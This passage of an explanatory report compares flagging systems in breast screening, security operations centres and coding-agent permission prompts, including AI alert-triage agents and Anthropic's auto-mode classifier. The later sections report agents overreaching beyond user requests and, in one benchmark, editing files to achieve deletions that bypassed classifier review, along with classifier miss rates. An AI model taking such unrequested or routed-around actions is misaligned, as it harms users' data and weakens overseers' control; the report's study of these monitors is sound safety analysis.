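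However, radiologists sent 5.2% of these examinations to a consensus conference with AI and 5.1% without, so the tag did not stop them from raising concerns. The comparison is also unadjusted and rests on only 45 cancers. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net led to the diagnosis of 204. Follow-up could still change this balance by revealing cancers that nobody found at screening.

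Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read, and recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI. The increase in cancers found would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%. Skipping these readings looks like a good use of radiologists' time, but the readings are also how a programme discovers cancers that the software wrongly calls normal. Without them, the programme would learn of a blind spot in the software only when women developed symptoms or a later screening found the cancer.

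### Resetting the threshold at a new site

A flagger's cutoff may not suit a new place or time, even if the flagger still ranks images well. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's AI at two London screening services with 12 sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The AI read 9,266 women's images, but its results did not affect their care. The researchers had chosen each service's cutoff using older data, mostly from 2016.

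The researchers checked the recall rates after about two weeks. The table compares the share of women the AI would have recalled with the share the first human reader wanted to recall, before and after the researchers changed the cutoff.

| Service | AI before | Human before | AI after | Human after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's rate to be no more than two percentage points above the human reader's. The new cutoff achieved this at the first service, but the gap at the second was still 5.3 points. By the same overall measure, the AI ranked images with cancer above those without as well as it had in the older data, but its scores had drifted upwards, so the old cutoff flagged too many women.

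One likely cause was new equipment. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model by the same manufacturer. Human readers had also become less likely to recall healthy women over the intervening years, especially at the second service. Differences between sites are common, and the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that a programme cannot rely on average accuracy figures from elsewhere without testing the AI on its own images.

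Running the AI without acting on its results let Kelly and colleagues discover the problem before it affected any patients. But recall rates show only whether an AI flags too many women. They don't measure how many cancers it misses. The two services found 73 cancers during the whole trial, too few to detect a modest fall in sensitivity. UK programmes screen women every three years, so a service that raises its cutoff to reduce recalls may wait that long to learn how many more cancers the change has caused it to miss.

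## Security operations centers

A security operations center (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks and investigates security alerts. Like doctors and radiologists, SOC analysts work with flags that software raises, but they get far more, and very few concern a successful attack. Analysts also use general warnings every day, such as published accounts of how a new kind of attack spreads.

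### How an alert reaches an analyst

Most alerts begin with a detection rule, which describes activity that could be part of an attack, such as one computer contacting hundreds of others within seconds. Monitoring software compares network traffic and system records with the rules and raises an alert when it finds a match. The alerts go to a central program that also holds logs from across the organisation and can combine several weak signals into one alarm. Analysts write many of the rules for combining signals, so they partly decide what the software flags.

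*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes how larger SOCs divide their analysts into tiers. Tier 1 analysts make the first check and escalate anything they can't resolve. Tier 2 analysts find out which systems an attack has reached, and can block traffic or disable an account. Higher tiers do specialised work such as threat hunting, the search for attackers that no alert has revealed. A mistake at the first check is especially serious, because the analyst who closes an alert may be the last person to look at it.

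### The Target breach

In 2013, attackers got into the network of Target, an American retailer, and installed software to steal customers' credit card data. According to *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), Target had installed a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye months earlier. The system detected the malicious software and raised a high-risk alarm. Target's security operations center (SOC) in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

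The detector and the first check both worked, but something went wrong in Minneapolis. Kokulu and colleagues say the reasons are unknown, while Alahmadi and colleagues suggest the team there may have been sceptical of the new system's alarms.

The system could also have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, this is common, because false alarms have made SOCs unwilling to let software take actions that could disrupt the business. Hospitals face a similar choice when deciding whether a drug alert should block an order.

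### Four years of alerts at one SOC

Researchers need a SOC's alerts and its records of successful attacks to find out how often alerts correspond to real attacks, but few organisations share them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, obtained both from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois. Its nine-member SOC protects thousands of servers with more than 17,000 users.

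The researchers analysed 115.6 million alerts that the SOC's network monitoring tool raised between April 2018 and July 2022. The SOC received about 134,700 of these alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, after a four-month gap in the data. It also received alerts from other tools, so its full load was higher.

In 2020, the SOC also introduced a system that automatically blocks the internet addresses behind certain alerts. It handled 45% of the alerts in the later period, which left about 13,800 a day. If all nine members had spent eight hours every day on the remaining alerts, they would have had about 19 seconds for each one.

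The table shows what caused the alerts in the later period.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt at an attack | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger (a correct alert with a legitimate cause) | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

The figures for failed attempts and benign triggers are minimums, because Yang and colleagues counted only clear cases. The unknown alerts could include more of both, as well as false alarms and attacks that the SOC never discovered.

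Only about one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, a precision about a thousand times lower than the 8.3% for flags in the earlier worked example. The precision of the SOC's alerts depends on what counts as a correct flag. If any attempted attack counts, precision was at least 27%, but most of those attempts were routine scans for weak points, which the SOC had already blocked and which needed no further attention.

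The number of alerts is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. Three successful attacks produced all 1,114 alerts, and one of them produced 1,101. Another produced a single alert, on a day with 24,920 others, and the SOC still detected the attack through the monitoring tool.

### Attacks that the alerts missed

Over the full four years, the SOC recorded 11 successful attacks. Network alerts revealed seven, users reported two, and the SOC learned of the other two from sources such as a mailing list for network administrators.

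In all four missed attacks, the intruder had taken over an existing user's account. Researchers log in to the center's computers from all over the world, so an intruder's login may not stand out. The monitoring tool was better at detecting what intruders did afterwards, especially if they scanned other computers or guessed passwords. It did not detect intruders who stole a small amount of data or sent a few fraudulent emails.

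Seven out of 11 is a sensitivity of 64%, but the true figure could be lower because the 11 include only attacks that someone eventually discovered. Quieter intrusions may have gone unnoticed.

Even when alerts reveal an attack, they can come late. In November 2021, an attacker entered a database server through an account with no password. The break-in set off no alert. Two minutes later, the attacker used the server to scan other computers, and the alerts began at 3:44 a.m. The server set off about 1,100 alerts in under four hours, compared with a four-hour average of 0.14 for a computer on the network. An analyst recognised the attack at 7:11 a.m. and cut the server off.

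The delay fits a wider pattern in the SOC's records, which go back to 2002. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. The SOC operates around the clock but has fewer people available at night.

Analysts might have noticed the database attack sooner if software had ranked computers by how unusual their alerts were. Yang and colleagues gave each computer a daily score based on how rare its types of alert were, and all three attacks in the later period scored far above the usual range. That is promising, but three attacks are too few to show how reliable such a ranking would be. The ranking also could not help with an attack that set off no alerts.

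### Correct alerts with innocent causes

Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. One said that 99% of their SOC's alarms were false positives, but that they still had to look at them. The interviewees used the term "false positive" for two different problems. In a false alarm, the software reports a security event that did not happen. In a benign trigger, it correctly detects what it is looking for, but the activity is legitimate or the organisation has decided to accept it.

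For example, a rule may look for old versions of Java, a widely used programming platform, because attackers can exploit them. A company that knowingly keeps an old version to run its older systems will set off the rule repeatedly. Interviewees thought most of their so-called false positives were benign triggers.

Yang and colleagues' data support this view. The largest group of benign triggers at Illinois, 2.7 million alerts, came from outside companies that the SOC had asked to test its defenses. Another 2.6 million were notices that the monitoring tool had failed to log something, and 1.4 million came mostly from partner organizations' websites hosted on the center's network.

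Many benign triggers were hard to identify because nobody had documented the activity behind them. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the automatic blocking system.

Better detection can reduce false alarms, but it won't remove benign triggers, because the software has already detected the activity correctly. To recognise these as harmless, the analyst or the software needs to know more about the organisation. One analyst investigated heavy traffic between a client and another company before learning that the client had just bought that company. Another SOC spent time on a surge of unusual traffic from a security tool that colleagues had installed without telling anyone. Hospital alerts about drugs that a patient already tolerates have the same weakness.

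Switching off a rule that causes false alarms can be dangerous. One SOC's client sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". This is also a database command that attackers can use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The SOC could not turn the rule off because the rule also detected real attacks.

### What analysts want from an alert

Alahmadi and colleagues used the interviews to derive five properties that would make alarms easier to check. An alarm should be reliable, meaning that its rule is specific and does not depend on details that attackers change often, such as internet addresses. It should also be explainable, so that analysts can see why the software raised it. Some commercial tools give only a one-sentence description and keep their logic secret, and interviewees said they had little respect for these tools' alarms.

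An alarm should also be analytical, helping analysts answer questions they would ask anyway, such as whether the activity is continuing. It should be contextual, taking account of the organisation's equipment and business. One analyst learned this from a client whose network went quiet on Fridays because its staff did not work that day. It should also be transferable, so that each organisation can adapt the detection method to its own network.

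Alahmadi and colleagues did not test whether alarms with these properties lead to better decisions. The properties should make alarms quicker to check and reduce benign triggers, but an attack that matches no rule would still raise no alarm.

### Do SOCs see false positives as a problem?

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 SOC analysts and managers, and 15 said that false positives were not a major issue. This seems to contradict a survey of 20 SOC staff by Alahmadi and colleagues, in which 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed.

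Part of the explanation may be that people who do not count benign triggers as false positives will report fewer false positives. But at least one manager in Kokulu and colleagues' study seems to have counted benign triggers, since the manager said that false positives increased when employees did things they were not supposed to. Another explanation is that frequent false positives need not be a major problem as long as the SOC keeps adjusting its rules, which all of Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees did. The same manager warned that removing every false positive would mean missing some real attacks.

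The interviewees were more concerned about what they could not see. Among those who answered the question, 71% of analysts and 60% of managers said they lacked a full view of the organisation's devices and network. Monitoring software can't raise alerts about a computer that isn't connected to it.

Analysts find it harder to judge how many attacks their tools miss than how many false alarms the tools raise. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, five people agreed that their tools frequently missed security events, six disagreed and nine were neutral. Analysts see false alarms every day, but they learn of a missed attack only if someone discovers it another way.

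### Right decisions with the wrong reasons

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well analysts judge alerts, which interviews do not show. The participants were 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe. They had 30 minutes to judge six cases that their own SOC had dealt with some weeks before, two of them real threats and four false alarms. They used their normal tools and gave a written reason for each decision.

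The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72 (83%). Someone who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, the analysts were right 19 times out of 24, were wrong four times and gave no answer once. Security software had already blocked both threats, so these mistakes would have done less harm than usual.

Their explanations were much weaker. Of the 57 reasons analysts gave for correct decisions, only 22 (39%) showed that they understood the cause of the alert. In one case, developers' ordinary work had set off the alerts, and a firewall rule specifically allowed their traffic. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one gave a valid explanation. Some said the activity just felt normal.

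An analyst's sense of what is normal helps when most alerts are harmless, but it could fail when an intruder behaves like an ordinary user, as in the four missed attacks at Illinois. An analyst who can't explain why an alert is harmless will also struggle to write a rule that prevents similar false alarms.

Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or in the SOC's database of equipment. They had not found it in the time they had, which was about five minutes for each case, far longer than the 19 seconds the Illinois team would have had. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who would explain the alerts well. The three best performers looked at several parts of each log and compared them with the database. Adding more information to an alert may therefore achieve little unless analysts can quickly see which parts matter.

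### Advisories, playbooks and hunts

SOCs also receive general warnings about attackers' methods and newly discovered software weaknesses. Security companies sell some of these warnings as feeds, known as threat intelligence, and others come from public advisories and blogs.

These warnings can also overload a SOC. Eleven of Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees considered their threat intelligence useful, but five said some feeds flooded them with poor or irrelevant information. One manager's SOC went from 17 to 20 terabytes of threat intelligence in two months. The manager said nobody could examine it all, and the team was trying to filter out half.

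A playbook gives analysts a set procedure for each type of alarm, including whom to inform. SOCs that serve many clients rely on playbooks most, because each client has its own requirements. A playbook can make checks more consistent, but an analyst usually opens it only after an alarm sounds.

General warnings can help analysts choose which alarms to check first. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 35% of participants said they considered newly announced weaknesses when sorting alarms. They were using general warnings (the announcements) together with flags (the alarms), as the reviewer did in the worked example.

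In a threat hunt, analysts start from a description of what attackers do and search the logs for signs of it, without waiting for an alert. One of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described such a search during the 2017 outbreak of WannaCry, malicious software that spread between computers and locked people's files. Security researchers quickly published blog posts about how it spread, and the interviewee's team used them to search for infections before any detection rules for WannaCry existed. The team was "finding things quite quickly".

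This is a clear example of a general warning leading to the discovery of something that flags could not yet detect, but it is one person's recollection and includes no numbers. In the same survey, 14 of 20 participants agreed that human analysts could detect unusual network activity that automated systems had missed, and one disagreed. But neither Alahmadi and colleagues nor Kokulu and colleagues counted the attacks that hunts uncovered. Yang and colleagues do not mention hunting among the ways the four missed attacks at Illinois were discovered.

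Analysts also have to split their time between hunts and alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues point out that analysts who spend their day checking alarms and adjusting rules have less time to look for sophisticated attacks. As in the worked example, though, checking fewer flags can be worthwhile if reviewers use the time saved to find problems that the flags would never reveal.

SOCs can also turn a description of an attack into a rule that flags similar ones. In one of the four missed attacks at Illinois, an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency on the center's computers, and the SOC wrote rules to detect this. When someone with an internal account later mined Bitcoin, the tool raised a single alert about it, among 24,920 others. The rules could not detect other kinds of attack, and attackers who know the rules may be able to avoid them.

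### AI agents that check alerts

AI agents could take over the first check, since they can search logs and read far more alerts than people can. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common ways of organising such an agent's work. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack, and selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which the attack had caused. The agent received one alert at a time, searched the logs for evidence, and dismissed or escalated the alert. All five methods used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

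Every method missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%. In the best method, which was also the simplest, the agent ran up to three searches and then decided. The worst method required the agent to ask and answer questions about its own decision, and processed more than six times as much text.

The agents often treated an unsuccessful search as evidence that nothing was wrong, though it may only mean that they searched for the wrong thing. An agent using ReAct, a method in which the result of each search guides the next, dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing and 30% when at least one returned a record. The mistake has no consequences when an alert is harmless, as most are, so it could be hard to notice in everyday use.

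Asking agents to review their own decisions made them less accurate. With one method, agents corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones. With another, they corrected 25 wrong decisions and reversed 132 right ones. In most of the changes under the first method, the agent had found no new evidence and had only reinterpreted what it already had. With four of the five methods, agents also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though only dismissal removes an alert from human view.

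Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to avoid these failures. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a proposed decision. A second challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's private reasoning. A third judges the dispute and can send the first back for more evidence. AIDA can dismiss an alert only with positive evidence that the activity is harmless or after a thorough enough investigation, so an empty search alone is not enough.

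With the same model and alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, or about 230, of which 218 came from the attack. In these tests, the judging agent corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones. AIDA also performed well with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, which suggests that much of the improvement came from how it organises the work.

AIDA wrongly escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. At that rate, the 13,800 alerts a day left for the Illinois team would produce about 160 unnecessary escalations. Nine people could check those far more carefully than they could check all 13,800 alerts.

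However, the test was easier than the work of a real SOC in some ways. The attack caused 18% of the alerts, while successful attacks caused only 0.01% of alerts at Illinois. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scans of a website for hidden folders or weak points, and only two came from the stage when the attacker gained greater control of a computer. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often AIDA would miss the most serious alerts.

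Escalated alerts need a deeper investigation, and AI models have done worse at this. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 25 attack scenarios from training sites for security analysts, with several questions about each. The best model answered every question correctly in only eight scenarios. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the two strongest models overall, correctly answered 87% of the questions in easy scenarios about the contents of a computer's memory, but only 33% in hard ones. The strongest models tested date from 2025, and their newer replacements may do considerably better.

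Benchmarks are also more common than evidence from working SOCs. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 studies of AI methods for sorting alerts and found that only a few had tested the methods in live operation.

### A rule against missing threats

One option for a SOC is to let AI close alerts only after tests show that it misses no threats. Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, tested this approach on past alerts from a large company's SOC. Chen and Long work at Baidu, a Chinese technology company. The system in *REFINE* writes instructions for an AI agent, tries them on 100 past alerts of one type and revises them repeatedly. It accepts a set of instructions only if the agent escalates every real threat among the 100. From the versions that pass, it picks the one with which the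 agent makes the most correct decisions. If none passes, people continue to check all the alerts.

Chen and colleagues then tested the accepted instructions on 150 later alerts of the same type. The table gives averages over three runs. The share of harmless alerts that the agent closed is calculated from its accuracy.

| Type of alert | Threats among the later alerts | Threats escalated | Harmless alerts closed |
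|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Access to stored passwords | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 5 | 100% | 98% |

The agent missed no threats in three of the four types, but it closed about 12 of the 60 threats in the fourth, suspicious programs. Its instructions had passed the test on earlier alerts, so passing did not guarantee safety on later ones. The same model with no special instructions escalated 77% of the threats in this fourth type, almost as many as the agent did.

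The perfect result for contact with attackers' servers is weak evidence, because there were only five threats to find. A system that missed one threat in three on average would still catch all five about 13% of the time.

The agent sometimes became more cautious, rather than less safe, when conditions changed. For alerts about stored passwords, it made the right decision on 91% of the earlier alerts but only 54% of the later ones. Most of the harmless later alerts came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier set, such as new security software. The agent escalated many of these but still caught all 19 threats. Escalating harmless alerts takes up analysts' time, but it is safer than closing alerts about real threats.

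The rule also depends on the analysts' past decisions, because Chen and colleagues counted an alert as a threat only if an analyst had escalated it. If analysts had wrongly closed some real threats, the system would treat those as harmless and could learn to close similar ones. Analysts in the study by Moosmann and colleagues made this mistake in four of their 24 judgments of real threats.

Chen and colleagues propose that people check a sample of the alerts the agent closes, and that the system rewrite its instructions as soon as they find a missed threat. As in the worked example, random checks take a long time to find a missed threat when threats are rare. If one in 10,000 closed alerts were a real threat, 100 checks a day would find one every 100 days on average.

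## Approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and also acts on a developer's computer, such as by running commands, deleting files or sending data over the internet. Security analysts usually see an alert after the suspicious activity has begun, but a developer can stop an agent's action before it happens, because many agents pause to ask for approval. This request, called a permission prompt, typically shows the proposed command for the developer to approve or reject. Checking the finished code is no substitute, because a command that deletes a database or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

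### A prompt on nearly every command

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for approval of every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the computer's operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Each prompt has the form of a per-instance flag, but it appears whether the action is harmless or dangerous. The prompts' sensitivity and false positive rate are both close to 100%, so their precision is no higher than the base rate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, 999 of every 1,000 prompts for commands concern harmless ones. The developer can stop the dangerous command when its prompt appears, but the prompt doesn't help them recognise it.

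An agent can ask for approval less often if it works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where its actions can do little harm. OpenAI's agent, Codex, asks only about actions that go outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, 720 of which would have interrupted the user. A separate AI reviewer approved 713 of these, so even with the sandbox, nearly all of the prompts would have been about actions the reviewer considered acceptable.

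The wording of a prompt may not help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt had shown the command but not its effect on the user's files. Some reports involved both.

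### How developers respond to prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex. But nearly all the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove inattention, just as frequent overrides of drug alerts do not.

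The comparison with plans is suggestive but not conclusive, because a developer may reject a safe plan in favor of a different design, while approving one command is a narrower decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that tools let people choose whether they are rejecting a single action or the whole approach.

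People's efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", a rule that permits almost anything. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat them as evidence of a lasting preference.

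Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands. They found that 64% of the developers often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, compared with 67% among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

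Developers who knew about the risks did not check agents' actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve freely may run into more problems, so the gap does not show that awareness makes people careless. But it also does not support the idea that a general warning about agents would make people read the prompts.

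Developers who inspected diffs, which show line-by-line changes to the code, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Perhaps a diff gives them something concrete to check. However, the developers reported all these habits themselves, and Wu and colleagues did not watch them work.

### How auto mode decides what to block

Anthropic offers an alternative to constant prompts called "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic made it the default on most plans in August 2026 and has since extended it to the rest.

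Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the design. Actions that only read or search files go ahead without review, and so do edits to files inside the project folder. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier, which works in two stages:

1. The classifier gives a quick yes or no without reasoning. Its instructions are to block if in doubt.
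2. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier looks at the same information again and reasons through it before making a final decision.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving something. It also hides the results of earlier commands, which could contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. As a result, if a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up that job or made up the name.

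Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Stage | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would stop about nine of them, along with roughly 850 harmless ones, so about 1% of the stopped actions would be dangerous. Both stages together would stop about eight, along with 40 harmless ones, so about 17% of the stopped actions would be dangerous. The two stages together also miss 17% of dangerous actions, but that estimate comes from only 52 cases,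 and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, auto mode pauses and the prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one so that the agent can try again.

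Nobody is there to answer a prompt when an agent runs unattended. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run once it reached either limit. Now the agent continues without the blocked action.

### The tester study

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to test how well people catch dangerous commands. The testers worked on coding tasks with an agent and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

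The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Alert fatigue during the session could explain the decline, but it can't explain most of the misses, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or they may not have understood the commands. The decline could also come from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% caught early and the 5% caught later come from different people. Testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to get through 50 prompts before the dangerous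 one appeared.

The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose from a bad command than developers working on their own projects, who might take more care. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether some people are consistently good at catching them.

The planted commands may have been easy for the classifier to catch, because it compares each action with what the user asked for, and a command unrelated to the task would stand out. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped during the study. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, although the 0.4% rate from March suggests that this one blocked far less.

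Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting data from a live product. The difference is in the same direction as in the tester study, but users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

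In adversarial testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### What people added to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people stopped six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
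|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone (89.0%).

People stopped only 5.2% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those that it blocked. They stopped six of the 116 missed commands, but would have stopped about 16 at their average rate of 13.6%. The gap is too large to put down to chance, so some commands were probably hard for both people and the classifier to recognise.

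These figures describe people who see every prompt, so they do not show how well someone would judge a few actions that a classifier had picked out. In the OpenAI snapshot, the AI reviewer rejected seven of the 720 actions. The agent found a safer alternative for four, which left three for the user. A person who gets three prompts instead of 720 has far more time for each and more reason to suspect that something is wrong.

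A person who reviews only the commands that the classifier blocks cannot catch the ones it misses. In the tester study, the six commands that only people stopped would have gone through. It matters more whether the reviewer upholds the classifier's correct blocks. If the testers had been able to overrule the classifier, and had approved the same commands as before, they would have reversed 800 of its 937 correct blocks, and only 137 dangerous commands would have been stopped.

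People would probably be less careless with rare prompts. Radiologists in the German screening study accepted about half of the safety net's rare alerts. But they could look at the marked spot and judge it themselves, while a developer may not be able to tell what a command will do.

An experiment with people who were not software developers suggests that reviewers do not necessarily look more closely when they get fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as deleting something. In a third group, an AI model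 reviewed the actions.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. However, the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that saw every action, and 14.5 points less than the group with AI review. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then mostly said yes. Users approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

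The remaining prompts were also more likely to involve unwanted actions. The five actions outside the four categories ran automatically, and all were legitimate. Someone who chose "ask" for every category therefore saw seven unwanted actions among 13 prompts (54%), compared with seven among 18 (39%) for someone who saw everything. Yan's experiment compared whole designs, so it can't show why people approved more. They may have felt that the agent was already under control because they had set the rules themselves. The rules selected actions by category, not by how suspicious they were, so a classifier's selection could work better.

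### Why an independent test found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. A typical request asked the agent to cancel the user's old job for a particular ticket, on a system that also held similarly named jobs it was meant to leave alone. The researchers listed in advance which items the agent could touch. An AI model used these lists to judge whether each action was safe, and agreed with a human checker in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

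The agent attempted 253 actions that would have changed something. The table shows how auto mode handled them.

| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier (160) | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| File edits that skipped the classifier (93) | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions (253) | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

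The overall miss rate of 81% is far above the 17% that Anthropic reported in March and the 11% in the tester study. Part of the difference comes from file edits, which auto mode allows without review. In the simulated systems, ordinary files inside the project folder listed the jobs and stored items. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited those files instead. The agent was using whatever tool was available, and Ji and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to evade the classifier.

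Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. That works for ordinary code but is less reassuring when changing a file immediately affects a running system. The current documentation still exempts most edits in the working folder, except those to some protected files.

Even among the actions that the classifier did review, it missed 70%, mainly because the cases were harder. The tester study used clearly dangerous commands, and Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work. AmPermBench placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the classifier had to determine exactly what the user had agreed to, which was already its main weakness in the March test. It also had no access to the results of the agent's searches, which might have shown which jobs belonged to whom. Ji and colleagues say that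 their rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% and should not be taken as an estimate for everyday use.

The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 32% of the safe ones. Across all these tasks, then, a block gave no indication that an action was unsafe, much like a prompt on every command. The results varied by task. When the agent was cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions and 6 of 57 safe ones. When it was restarting services, auto mode blocked 1 of 4 unsafe actions and 13 of 40 safe ones, partly because the agent kept retrying blocked commands and each attempt counted separately.

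Auto mode made little difference to the final results. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. The test used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the version of auto mode available in April 2026, so later versions may do better.

### Choosing what to review personally

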